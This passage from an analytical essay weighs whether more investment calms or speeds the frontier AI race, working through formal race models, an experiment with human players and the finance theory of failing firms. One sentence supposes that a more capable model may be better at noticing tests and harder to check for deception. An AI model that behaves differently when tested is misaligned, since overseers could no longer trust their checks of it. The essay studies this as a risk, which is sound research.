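Remmelt called the point about cheap computing power "solid" and worried about it, because the chips would last at least three years and researchers who no longer had to ship products might use them to invent something more efficient. He was less persuaded that failures would stay isolated. The industry depends on investors believing in future returns, and a leading company's collapse could destroy that belief. He also conceded that a crash wouldn't be enough without an organised movement to take advantage of it.

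A crash in share prices might not reduce investment by much. In an exchange on Benjamin Todd's Substack, one side argued that a burst bubble would slow the growth of computing power and drive people out of the field. The other agreed that this would happen if investment fell and stayed down, but thought shares could crash without investment falling far.

Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, objects to the political half of the argument. He thinks progress would continue because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres. He also expects that people who had warned about powerful AI would look foolish, and that policies against catastrophic risks would lose what support they have. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes Todd's similar prediction that safety advocates "could get branded as alarmists" and that new policy would become harder to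 pass for some years. Their funding might shrink too, because many of their donors hold AI shares.

Remmelt and Leicht both expect a public backlash. Remmelt wants to build a coalition out of it, while Leicht fears that populist politicians would use it to push aside more careful policy. Remmelt partly agrees with Leicht about messaging, because he thinks people would ridicule talk of powerful AI after a crash and campaigners would need other arguments. Leicht accepts that a small crash could help if it stopped policymakers from judging AI's dangers by the latest product launch.

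Remmelt's argument also has a timing problem. A law takes months or years to pass, but a laboratory with three months of cash can release a faulty model next week. If the calming view is right that desperate companies take more risks, the start of a crash would be the most dangerous part, and legal limits would come after it.

### Where the three views part

The views that money calms the race, that it speeds the race up and that it matters little disagree on four main questions:

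1. **Which pressure dominates?** Laboratories may be more afraid of going bankrupt or of being overtaken.
2. **What do laboratories spend extra money on?** It could pay for safety work and delays, or for more chips and faster training.
3. **What does scarcity do?** It might make laboratories gamble, slow them down, or leave them too weak to resist regulation.
4. **What obligations come with the money?** Investors and suppliers may leave a laboratory free to wait, or they may expect growth that makes waiting harder.

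## Whether laboratories fear bankruptcy or fear falling behind

More capital relieves only the fear of bankruptcy, so how much it would calm the race depends on how much of the race that fear explains. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The best available evidence is a handful of formal models of AI races, which mostly leave money out, and one experiment with human players.

### Races in which nobody can go broke

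*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams might cut safety to finish first even when none is short of money. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding a disaster, and more safety slows the team down.

How far the teams cut safety depends partly on "enmity", which is how much a team minds another team winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with an expected payoff for each team, which simplifies to

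> payoff = S × [1/n + (1 − e) × (n − 1)/n]

where S is the chance of avoiding disaster, n is the number of teams and e is enmity. If e is 0, a team gains as much from a rival's safe victory as from its own, so it has no reason to cut safety. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. With three teams and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, a team's expected payoff is 0.8 in the friendly case and about 0.27 in the hostile one.

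A team's bank balance might affect e, the level of enmity, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. A laboratory that would go bankrupt if it came second has a strong reason to fear losing, while one with years of cash could recover. Money can't do much about enmity that has other causes, such as the belief that a rival would use the technology badly.

### When two firms can hold each other back

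The teams in that model choose their safety levels once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, slower than full speed. It represents how capable AI can become before it outruns safety research and the institutions that have to deal with it.

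Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A disaster can strike at any moment while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. The simplest version has a constant rate of disaster, λ, whenever the leader is above the threshold. Let g be the speed of the threshold as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. Then:

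- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last, because both firms would rather race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing can't last, because a firm would slow down even if its rival didn't.
- If λ is in between, either can last. Both firms would do better by pacing, but neither gains from slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

The two cutoffs differ because of β. When both firms slow down, each gives up some growth but suffers less from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone gives up the same growth without reducing the harm from its rival's progress.

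A long runway resembles a lower discount rate in this model. A laboratory that may not exist in a year has less reason to care about later profits, just as an impatient laboratory would. Fudenberg and Koh show that a lower discount rate favours pacing when the danger grows as the leader moves further above the threshold. The worst danger then comes late in the race, and a patient firm gives it more weight.

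In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The danger rises in proportion to the leader's distance above the threshold, and they convert it into an equivalent constant rate, which they call the effective hazard. At a discount rate of 3, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing can last. Putting other discount rates into their formula changes the outcome. At a rate of 2, the effective hazard is about 1.12 and racing can't last. At a rate of 8, it is about 0.41 and pacing can't last. (The model's unit of time is arbitrary, so a rate of 3 doesn't mean 300% a year.)

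So firms' patience can determine whether they race, but only if the danger grows with distance above the threshold. If the danger is constant above the threshold, the discount rate drops out of the comparison and a longer runway wouldn't help.

Funding safety research is like raising g, which lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold moves at nine-tenths of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so much smaller dangers would make firms hold back. But g is fixed in the model, so no firm can buy faster safety progress. In Gan's model, laboratories respond to more safety research partly by speeding up.

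Both comparisons are analogies, because in the model development costs nothing and neither firm can run out of cash. Fudenberg and Koh asked when rivals could restrain each other without government help, not whether investors could restrain them.

They also found a way money could make pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. The longer it can hide, the larger the lead. For intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. A rich laboratory can afford to go longer without releasing anything, as Safe Superintelligence has done, which leaves everyone else guessing how far ahead it is. Outside evaluators who could report on unreleased models would help, whatever the laboratory's finances.

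Patience isn't enough by itself, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't restart, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that rivalry leads even patient firms to take excessive risks. Firms can keep going until disaster strikes if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped and have little trust that it ever will.

That paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer one, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Alphabet owns DeepMind, so Hassabis was probably not worried about running short of cash. But chief executives may find it easier to blame rivals in public than to admit that their company can't afford to wait.

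### How much danger a laboratory accepts to save a month

Gan's "hurdle" is how much danger another month of delay must remove before a racing laboratory will accept the delay. Putting dollar values on his model shows where the 8.3% hurdle for three laboratories comes from.

Suppose three evenly matched laboratories will each be worth $100bn if they finish without a catastrophe, and one of them will also win a prize of $300bn. Each then expects $200bn, including $100bn from its one-in-three chance of winning the prize. One of them is deciding whether to finish a month sooner.

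1. **Impatience.** At Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25% of $200bn, or $0.5bn.
2. **The contest.** In his calibration, a month's head start raises the laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 35%. That is worth about $5bn, or 2.5% of $200bn.
3. **The danger.** A catastrophe would destroy the whole $200bn. The laboratory therefore gives up the month only if its own extra speed would add at least 2.75% to the danger.
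4. **The share it ignores.** A laboratory's own speed accounts for a third of the danger that the industry would add if all three sped up together. Its 2.75% therefore corresponds to 8.25% for the industry as a whole, which rounds to 8.3%.

For any number of laboratories, the formula is

> hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. The contest therefore supplies 7.5 points of the hurdle.

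At a κ of 0.075, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, so the race isn't winner-take-all. This moderate advantage still makes the laboratories accept 33 times as much danger per month saved as they would under a common rule that set one pace for all three.

The rule works so well because no laboratory gains a head start when they all speed up, and because it takes the whole danger into account. A single laboratory that slowed to the pace set by the common rule would achieve much less. Its rivals would cut the share of computing power they put into capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under the common rule. A single laboratory with enough money to be as patient as it liked would therefore reduce the danger, but most of it would remain.

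### Adding bankruptcy to the model

Gan's model leaves out bankruptcy, but it is easy to add. He doesn't do this himself, so the calculations below are not his.

Suppose each laboratory has a chance b of going bankrupt in any month before it finishes, and that bankruptcy leaves its owners with nothing. Finishing a month sooner then avoids one month of that danger, so b works just like extra impatience:

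> hurdle = N × (r + b) + κ × (N − 1) × π

With three laboratories, survival pressure adds 3b to the hurdle, where b is the monthly chance of bankruptcy. This equals the 7.5 points that the contest adds when b is 2.5%, or about a 26% chance of going bankrupt within a year.

To connect this with runways, suppose a laboratory has a 90% chance of success each time it needs to raise money. With a runway of 12 months, it has to raise money once a year. With a runway of three months, it has to do so four times, and its chance of surviving the year falls to about 66%. Spreading the danger evenly over the year gives these hurdles:

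| Position of all three laboratories | Chance of failing within a year | Added by impatience | Added by bankruptcy | Added by the contest | Hurdle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No danger of bankruptcy | 0% | 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.3% |
| 12-month runway | 10% | 0.75 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 10.9% |
| Bankruptcy and contest equal | 26% | 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.8% |
| Three-month runway | 34% | 0.75 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 18.6% |

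Lengthening the runway from three to 12 months lowers the hurdle by 7.7 points. Removing the risk of bankruptcy entirely lowers it by only another 2.6 points, and no amount of money gets it below 8.3%. On these numbers, money helps laboratories that are nearly broke much more than those that already have a year or more of runway.

Lower hurdles don't always lead to much slower development, though. Gan's paper includes a case in which the contest matters twice as much, which happens to have the same 15.8% hurdle as the third row. We can therefore use his results to see what happens when the two pressures are equally strong and we remove one or both:

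| Pressures on the laboratories | Hurdle | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bankruptcy and contest | 15.8% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Contest only | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Bankruptcy only | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Neither | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |

The middle rows match because b was chosen to make them match. Removing either pressure alone adds less than four months, because the other is enough to keep the laboratories moving quickly. Almost all the benefit comes from removing both. If that is roughly right, abundant capital would do far more alongside an agreement to slow down than it would do alone. Such an agreement would likewise do far more with abundant capital, since laboratories that expected to run out of money would have a strong reason to break it.

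The extension leaves out a lot:

- It treats the chance of bankruptcy as constant, when in practice a laboratory might be safe for months and then in serious danger as its cash runs out.
- It assumes that owners lose everything, although a larger company might buy a failing laboratory for a good price.
- It gives every laboratory the same finances, and ignores how much the others would gain if one of them failed.
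- It assumes that speed doesn't affect the monthly chance of bankruptcy. Faster development needs more chips, which could drain the cash sooner, but an early release could also bring in customers and investors.

A more basic problem is that the model can't show which pressure dominates. Gan chose κ to produce an assumed speed, so the contest accounts for all 7.5 points that impatience doesn't explain. If the model included a 14% chance of bankruptcy within a year and kept the same assumed speed, bankruptcy would explain half of those points and the contest the other half. At 26%, bankruptcy would explain all of them and κ would be zero. The model would fit equally well in all three cases.

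The comparison also depends on how dangerous the technology is. The 8.3% applies if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25%, Gan's hurdle is 1.7%, and about one percentage point of that comes from the contest. The risk of bankruptcy would then have as large an effect as the contest if the chance of failure were only about 4% a year.

We would need to know how likely the leading laboratories are to fail. It is hard to believe that Anthropic has a 26% chance of failing in the year after raising $105bn, and Google DeepMind's chance must be close to zero. A 2% annual chance of failure would add only half a point to the hurdle, which is far less than 7.5 points but still half of what the contest adds in the less dangerous case. For a young laboratory with no revenue and a few months of cash, survival pressure could easily be greater than pressure from the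 contest.

### What happens when money brings in another laboratory

In Gan's model, the hurdle is 5.0% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each additional laboratory gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and makes each responsible for a smaller share of the danger. Two laboratories take about 28 months and run a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three take 18 months and run a 75% chance, and four take less than 15 months and run an 81% chance.

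More capital might reduce laboratories' risk of bankruptcy, but it might also do harm by funding another competitor. Suppose investors fund three laboratories so well that a 10% yearly chance of bankruptcy disappears. In the extended model, the hurdle falls from 10.9% to 8.3%. If investors also fund a fourth laboratory, the hurdle rises back to 10.6%, which erases nearly all of the improvement.

The increase from each new laboratory depends on an assumption about danger. Gan's main version holds the industry's total danger fixed at a given speed and divides it among the laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, the contest's contribution peaks at three laboratories, and each may develop a little more slowly when a fourth arrives. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five laboratories, because there are more sources of it.

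Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. None of these models includes a threshold for how good a new laboratory must be to count as a competitor. A start-up with $1bn and no competitive model probably doesn't frighten the leaders much, but one with a famous founder and $24bn might.

### An experiment with human players

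Models rely on assumptions about how people will respond to a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested those responses in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

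In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth there was a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

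From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that players who took more risks in a separate gambling task would make more unsafe choices, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found the one described in the paper's title.

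That pattern is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would choose it about 57% of the time. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that controlled for each player's opening move. Without that control, it was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113).

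Whether falling behind encouraged unsafe development also depended on the player's previous choice. Adding up the paper's estimates suggests that, among players who had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Falling behind therefore seems to have tempted only players who had been careful.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that the player would do the same rose by about 80%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This effect appeared in every version of the analysis that included the rival's last move. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that they panic when they fall behind.

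The game's rules could also have produced some of the recklessness among players who were behind. An unsafe choice always paid more in the current round, and only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had no financial reason to be careful. A nearly bankrupt company is in a similar position, but these players were in it because they were behind in the race, not because they were short of money.

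The experiment didn't vary wealth. Everyone played under the same financial terms, and nobody could run out of money and drop out. Every player also had exactly one rival, so there was no group without competition for comparison. The experiment shows that people will take risks in a race without any fear of bankruptcy, but not whether that fear would have made them take more risks or a large bank balance would have made them take fewer. The players were also competing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, under conditions very different from those of running a laboratory.

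*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with advanced language models as the players, and added a version with more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's. The experiment again varied the maximum risk of a setback, so it doesn't separate the two pressures either.

A small change to the game would separate the fear of bankruptcy from the fear of falling behind. Each player could start with a cash balance that shrinks every round, and have to leave the game when it reaches zero. The experimenters could then vary the starting balance and the distance to the rival independently. If money calms a race, players with large balances should choose safe development more often than players with small ones who are equally far behind.

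## Whether cheaper inputs buy more safety or more speed

A lab that raises more money will probably spend some of it on safety and some on speed. Its models can become more dangerous even if it increases spending on both by the same proportion, because safety may get harder as models become more capable. Jensen and colleagues' model of this problem is probably the closest that formal theory has come to describing how cheap capital affects an AI race.

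### How firms divide their computing power

In the model, each firm buys computing power at a set price and divides it between performance and safety. Two equations describe what it gets:

> p = B × Xp^β
>
> s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is how well the firm's system performs, and s is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster (s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance). Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing power that go into performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive computing power is in each use. The exponents α and β measure how strongly results respond to more computing power. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much computing power to double its performance.

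θ measures the strength of the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the firm does more safety work. If θ is 2, doubling performance cuts those odds to a quarter. A negative θ means better systems are easier to make safe.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a firm's chance of winning the race is its share of all firms' total performance. The winner gets a prize, but a disaster wipes out the prize and can cause further losses for every firm. They solve one version in which any firm can cause the disaster and another in which only the winner can.

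In this model, cheap capital takes the form of a low price for computing power. If investors accept a lower return, each chip costs the laboratory less. A discount from a cloud company has the same effect, and Jensen and colleagues give Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. A one-off gift of cash would change nothing in the model, because every firm can already buy all the computing power it considers worth the price. The model therefore describes laboratories that are already rich enough to compete, and it leaves out the risk of bankruptcy.

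### When computing power gets cheaper for everyone

Suppose a firm multiplies the computing power in both uses by c. The extra safety work multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by c^α. The rest raises performance by a factor of c^β, which multiplies the odds by c^(−θβ). Together:

> new odds = old odds × c^(α − θβ)

More computing power, split in the same proportions, makes a firm safer if θ is less than α/β and less safe if θ is greater. A doesn't appear in this condition, so extra money can still do harm even if safety work is cheap today.

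The table starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster and sets α and β to 0.5. In the third column, the firm doubles its computing power and keeps dividing it the same way. In the last column, the price of computing power halves and two identical firms each choose new amounts for both uses.

| Strength of the safety tax (θ) | Odds multiplied by | Chance of avoiding a disaster, same division | Chance if firms choose again |
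| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 74% | 79% |

The figures in the last column come from solving Jensen and colleagues' equations for firms that lose only the prize in a disaster, a case for which the paper doesn't report these figures. When θ is 2, each firm roughly doubles its safety computing but raises its performance computing by only about half, because the growing danger threatens the prize. That avoids most of the loss of safety, though both firms still end up slightly less safe. The firms in this model put two-thirds of their computing power into safety even before the price falls, which is surely far more than any real laboratory does, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

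The percentages are for one firm. If each of two firms has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that neither causes one is 64%.

Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line, θ = α/β, when identical firms choose freely. They couldn't prove most of their results algebraically, so they solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. Those claims could still fail for combinations they didn't try.

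### How quickly safety gets harder

Nobody seems to have measured θ for a frontier model. It is too high, meaning above α/β, exactly when a firm has to increase its safety computing faster than its performance computing to keep the odds constant. With both exponents at 0.5 and θ at 2, a firm that uses four times as much computing power for performance needs 16 times as much for safety. So if each new generation of models needs a larger share of a laboratory's computing power to reach the same level of safety, cheaper computing power is probably making the race more dangerous.

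The evidence that might suggest a low θ is mostly about everyday faults. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Bai and colleagues found that helpful and harmless chatbots improved in similar ways as the models grew larger. Jensen and colleagues also admit that researchers know much less about how computing power affects safety than about how it affects performance.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which extra safety work doesn't make a model less useful. One company provides an AI model, and competing businesses, such as travel agencies, use it to serve their customers. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies and the provider can each pay for more safety training, which reduces such errors.

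Competition generally leads the agencies in this market to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because it can't charge the agencies for the full benefit of its safety work. Frontier laboratories are in the provider's position, so even a market that rewards safety may not reward them enough.

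Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the market probably works less well. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

θ probably differs from one danger to another. A model that follows instructions better may be easier to keep polite, while one that is better at noticing tests may be harder to check for deception. The same money could then reduce the faults that customers complain about and increase the dangers that they never see.

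### Giving one laboratory far more than its rivals

Funding a single laboratory also changes who is ahead. If β is 0.5, a firm that uses twice as much computing for performance as its only rival performs 1.41 times as well and wins 59% of the time. With 100 times as much, it performs 10 times as well and wins 91% of the time.

A firm with a large lead has little to gain from going faster. When two firms are level, a 1% improvement in performance raises one firm's chance of winning from 50% to 50.25%. For a firm that already wins 91% of the time, the same improvement adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The leading firm can gain more by making sure that a disaster doesn't destroy the prize.

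Jensen and colleagues find that the chance of disaster falls towards zero as one firm's computing power becomes almost free, because the other firms can hardly compete and the favoured firm uses its cheap computing power to make its system safe. But unless θ is fairly low, a small discount makes disaster more likely, and only a much larger one makes it less likely.

This result supports giving one laboratory much more money than everyone else, even if that laboratory isn't unusually careful. In the model, a firm becomes safe because it no longer has serious competition, so the result is a stronger argument for creating a monopoly than for rewarding good intentions.

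The result also assumes that firms lose something beyond the prize in a disaster, and that the prize doesn't grow with performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't strictly true if firms want advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Real laboratories almost certainly do, because a better model can bring in more revenue even without rivals, and managers who think AI will cure diseases won't want to wait just because they are winning.

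No laboratory had such a lead in late 2026. Anthropic would need far more than another record share sale to make both OpenAI and Google give up. Even then, the profits of an unchallenged leader might attract new companies, which can't happen in the model because its set of firms is fixed.

### Giving a careful laboratory somewhat more

A moderate advantage reduces the pressure on the leading firm and increases it on its rival. When the leader wins 59% of the time, a 1% improvement in its performance raises its chance of winning by 0.41% of its previous value. The same improvement by the rival raises the rival's chance by 0.59%. Both figures were 0.5% when the firms were level. The leader may therefore spend more on safety while its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the overall effect depends on which firm changes its behavior more.

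Jensen and colleagues test whether it helps to favour the more careful firm by comparing the results of giving a half-price discount to each of two rivals. One firm knows how hard safety is, and the other underestimates the difficulty.

If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is wildly overconfident, giving the discount to the careful firm does more good than giving it to the rival. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, giving the rival the discount can do more good, and giving it to the careful firm can make a disaster more likely than giving it to nobody. If either firm can cause a disaster, the careful firm may not be the better choice even when the rival is wildly overconfident.

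They also try another definition of carefulness, in which both firms understand how hard safety is but one believes it would lose more in a disaster. Funding the *less* careful firm is then often safer. If the careful firm falls behind, it won't cut safety much because it fears a disaster, but the less careful firm will. Easing the pressure on the less careful firm can therefore prevent more danger than giving the careful one extra money for safety.

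In one example, a careful firm puts the cost of a disaster at twice its rival's estimate. For every value of θ tested, the discount does more good when it goes to the rival. In another, safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, and when θ is high the discount does more good at the careful firm. An investor would need to know a lot about the technology to tell which example is closer to reality.

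These results are awkward for a laboratory that asks for money on the grounds that it is more careful than its rivals. The favourable ones apply to Anthropic only if it is so far ahead that its rivals can't compete, or if those rivals think safety is trivially easy. The second seems no more realistic than the first. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, which it would have had no reason to do if it thought safety was trivially easy.

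The firms in the model all want to win and care about safety only because a disaster would hurt them. Jensen and colleagues agree that their argument wouldn't apply to a firm that cared purely about safety. Such a firm could put all the extra money into safety, so its rivals would have no faster competitor to worry about. Anthropic could reply that it isn't like the firms in the model, but it also uses its money to train and sell frontier models.

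Another possible reply is that rivals in the model never copy a careful firm's safety work, but Amodei hopes they will in a "race to the top". A laboratory that developed a cheap safety method and gave it away could make its rivals safer as well as itself. I would rely on this reply more than on Anthropic's intentions to defend the argument for funding Anthropic, because outsiders can check whether other laboratories use its methods.

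Investors may back whichever laboratory gets the best results. Jensen and colleagues also consider two firms, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing power. When θ is high, a discount for the stronger firm is safer than one for the weaker firm or for both. At the highest values they tried, giving no discount is safer still. So concentrating money on the leader may be the least dangerous way to fund the race, but that doesn't make it a good way to improve safety.

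### When laboratories divide a fixed budget

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. A gift of cash therefore changes what firms can do, unlike in the pricing model. It makes AGI less dangerous if few firms are racing but more dangerous if many are.

The effect reverses at a critical number of firms. With fewer firms, each expects to benefit from reaching AGI, even allowing for the danger, so it probably has more to protect and is more willing to spend new money on safety. With more, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

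In this model, dividing the same amount of money among more firms also makes AGI more dangerous, because they spend more of it on speed. For example, $60bn shared by three firms is safer than $60bn shared by six. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could try to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, "so that they have room to pursue both safety and new capability".

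Investors have followed about half of this advice. They have supported the leading laboratories, but nobody has limited how many companies can compete. It is also unclear whether the industry has more or fewer companies than the critical number, which presumably depends on how profitable and how dangerous AGI turns out to be. If it already has more, increasing everyone's funding would make things worse even if no new company joined.

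In this model, a careful laboratory does better if it can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, because they should then slow down as well. In the pricing model, a discount can have the opposite effect because the favoured firm also uses some of it to improve performance. Funding a careful laboratory therefore seems more likely to help if rivals can see that the money isn't paying for speed.

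Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that would do this by giving a firm cheap computing power in return for a promised level of safety. Neither model can show whether such a promise would last. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as static because its firms decide only once, and the same is true of firms in the pricing model. A real laboratory could accept the discount, keep its promise for a year and then break it when a rival released something better.

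### Requiring every laboratory to spend more on safety

Governments could instead require every laboratory to use a fixed share of its computing power for safety. Gan tests this in his model of three racing laboratories, which normally devote 5% of it to safety, 50% to capability research and 45% to serving customers.

| Required safety share | Capability research chosen by racing laboratories | Left for customers | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance if a common rule also sets the pace |
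| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 21 percentage points, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster. They race faster because each extra month of delay removes less danger when there is more safety research, so fewer delays meet Gan's 8.3% threshold. His results for more productive safety research suggest that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46% if the laboratories had kept capability research at 50%. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the potential reduction.

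Gan probably overstates how strongly the laboratories would respond. When they put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, they have none left for customers. They can do this because Gan counts only what they will be worth at the end of the race, not what they earn along the way. A real laboratory that stopped serving customers would lose its revenue and have to justify that to investors.

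Gan also assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the total. This matters a great deal for the effect of money, because a laboratory that doubled its computing power and divided it as before would speed up capability research but not safety research. Raising the share also has diminishing returns. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half rises with the square root of the share, so five times the share makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

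Gan (2026) asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* who should give up the computing power that safety research needs. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new models arrive. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but keeps existing models in use for longer.

In one model, a single laboratory has a regulator that won't let customers lose more than about two months' worth of service. Taking computing power from customers, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This is probably the most encouraging result in these models for people who think money makes laboratories safer, because a laboratory that turns customers away loses revenue, and a rich one can survive that much more easily than one with three months of cash.

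But the computing that serves a laboratory's customers may not be enough to supply the extra safety work. Gan calculates from one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, customers would lose less if the extra safety computing came from capability research. That would slow the laboratory, and a large bank balance would not stop its rivals from overtaking it.

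## Whether scarcity makes organisations reckless

Most models of the AI race leave out bankruptcy, so they can't show how companies behave as they approach it. Studies of older industries are more useful, because airlines, factories, oil companies and drug developers have run short of money, and researchers can check what they did.

A company can be reckless by betting on something that will probably fail, or by skimping on the maintenance, training and testing that prevent accidents. A laboratory that releases an untested model to impress investors does both. Most of the theory is about risky bets, but the best evidence is about skimping.

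### Why the owners of a failing company might gamble

The theory behind gambling for resurrection goes back to *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which analyses the conflicts of interest that arise when a company raises money from lenders and outside shareholders. (This is Michael Jensen, who later wrote about free cash flow.)

Suppose a company owes its lenders $100m. If it plays it safe, it will be worth $90m when the debt falls due. It could instead try a risky project that has a 20% chance of leaving it worth $150m and an 80% chance of leaving it worth $20m.

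On average, the gamble leaves the company worth $46m, which is $44m less than the safe course. But lenders get paid first. If the company plays safe, the lenders take the whole $90m and the owners get nothing. If it gambles and wins, the lenders take $100m and the owners keep $50m. If it gambles and loses, the owners get nothing, just as they would have if it had played safe. The owners therefore prefer the gamble, which is worth $10m to them on average, but it reduces the lenders' expected repayment from $90m to $36m.

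Now suppose the company also has some cash in the bank:

| Cash | Owners expect from playing safe | Owners expect from gambling | Better for the owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $10m | Gambling |
| $20m | $10m | $14m | Gambling |
| $25m | $15m | $15m | No difference |
| $40m | $30m | $18m | Playing safe |
| $80m | $70m | $26m | Playing safe |
| $200m | $190m | $146m | Playing safe |

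With $40m, the owners have something to lose, so they avoid the gamble. Less than $25m wouldn't stop them from gambling. Beyond $80m, they bear the gamble's entire $44m loss, so more cash gives them no additional reason to avoid it. As in the extended version of Gan's model, money matters most to a company close to failure.

The example depends on the debt. Without it, the owners would expect $90m from playing safe and $46m from gambling, so they would play safe even with no cash. Frontier laboratories have raised most of their money by selling shares, so the textbook version of the theory doesn't fit them very well.

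A laboratory without debt could still gamble, like the poor laboratory in the first example, if only an impressive release would bring investors back.

Founders of private companies can also be in the same position as the owners in the example. Their investors often hold preferred shares, which let them get their money back before the founders get anything if the company is sold. Those shares usually turn into ordinary ones when a company lists on the stock market, so the comparison fits a young laboratory better than it fits Anthropic.

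Like lenders, the people a company harms can be left with losses it can't cover. If a faulty model causes $500m of damage and the company that released it is worth $20m, its owners can lose only the $20m, and the victims bear the rest. A company worth $10bn could have to pay for all of it. A richer company therefore has more to lose in court, at least where the courts would hold it responsible. More capital wouldn't help much with a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

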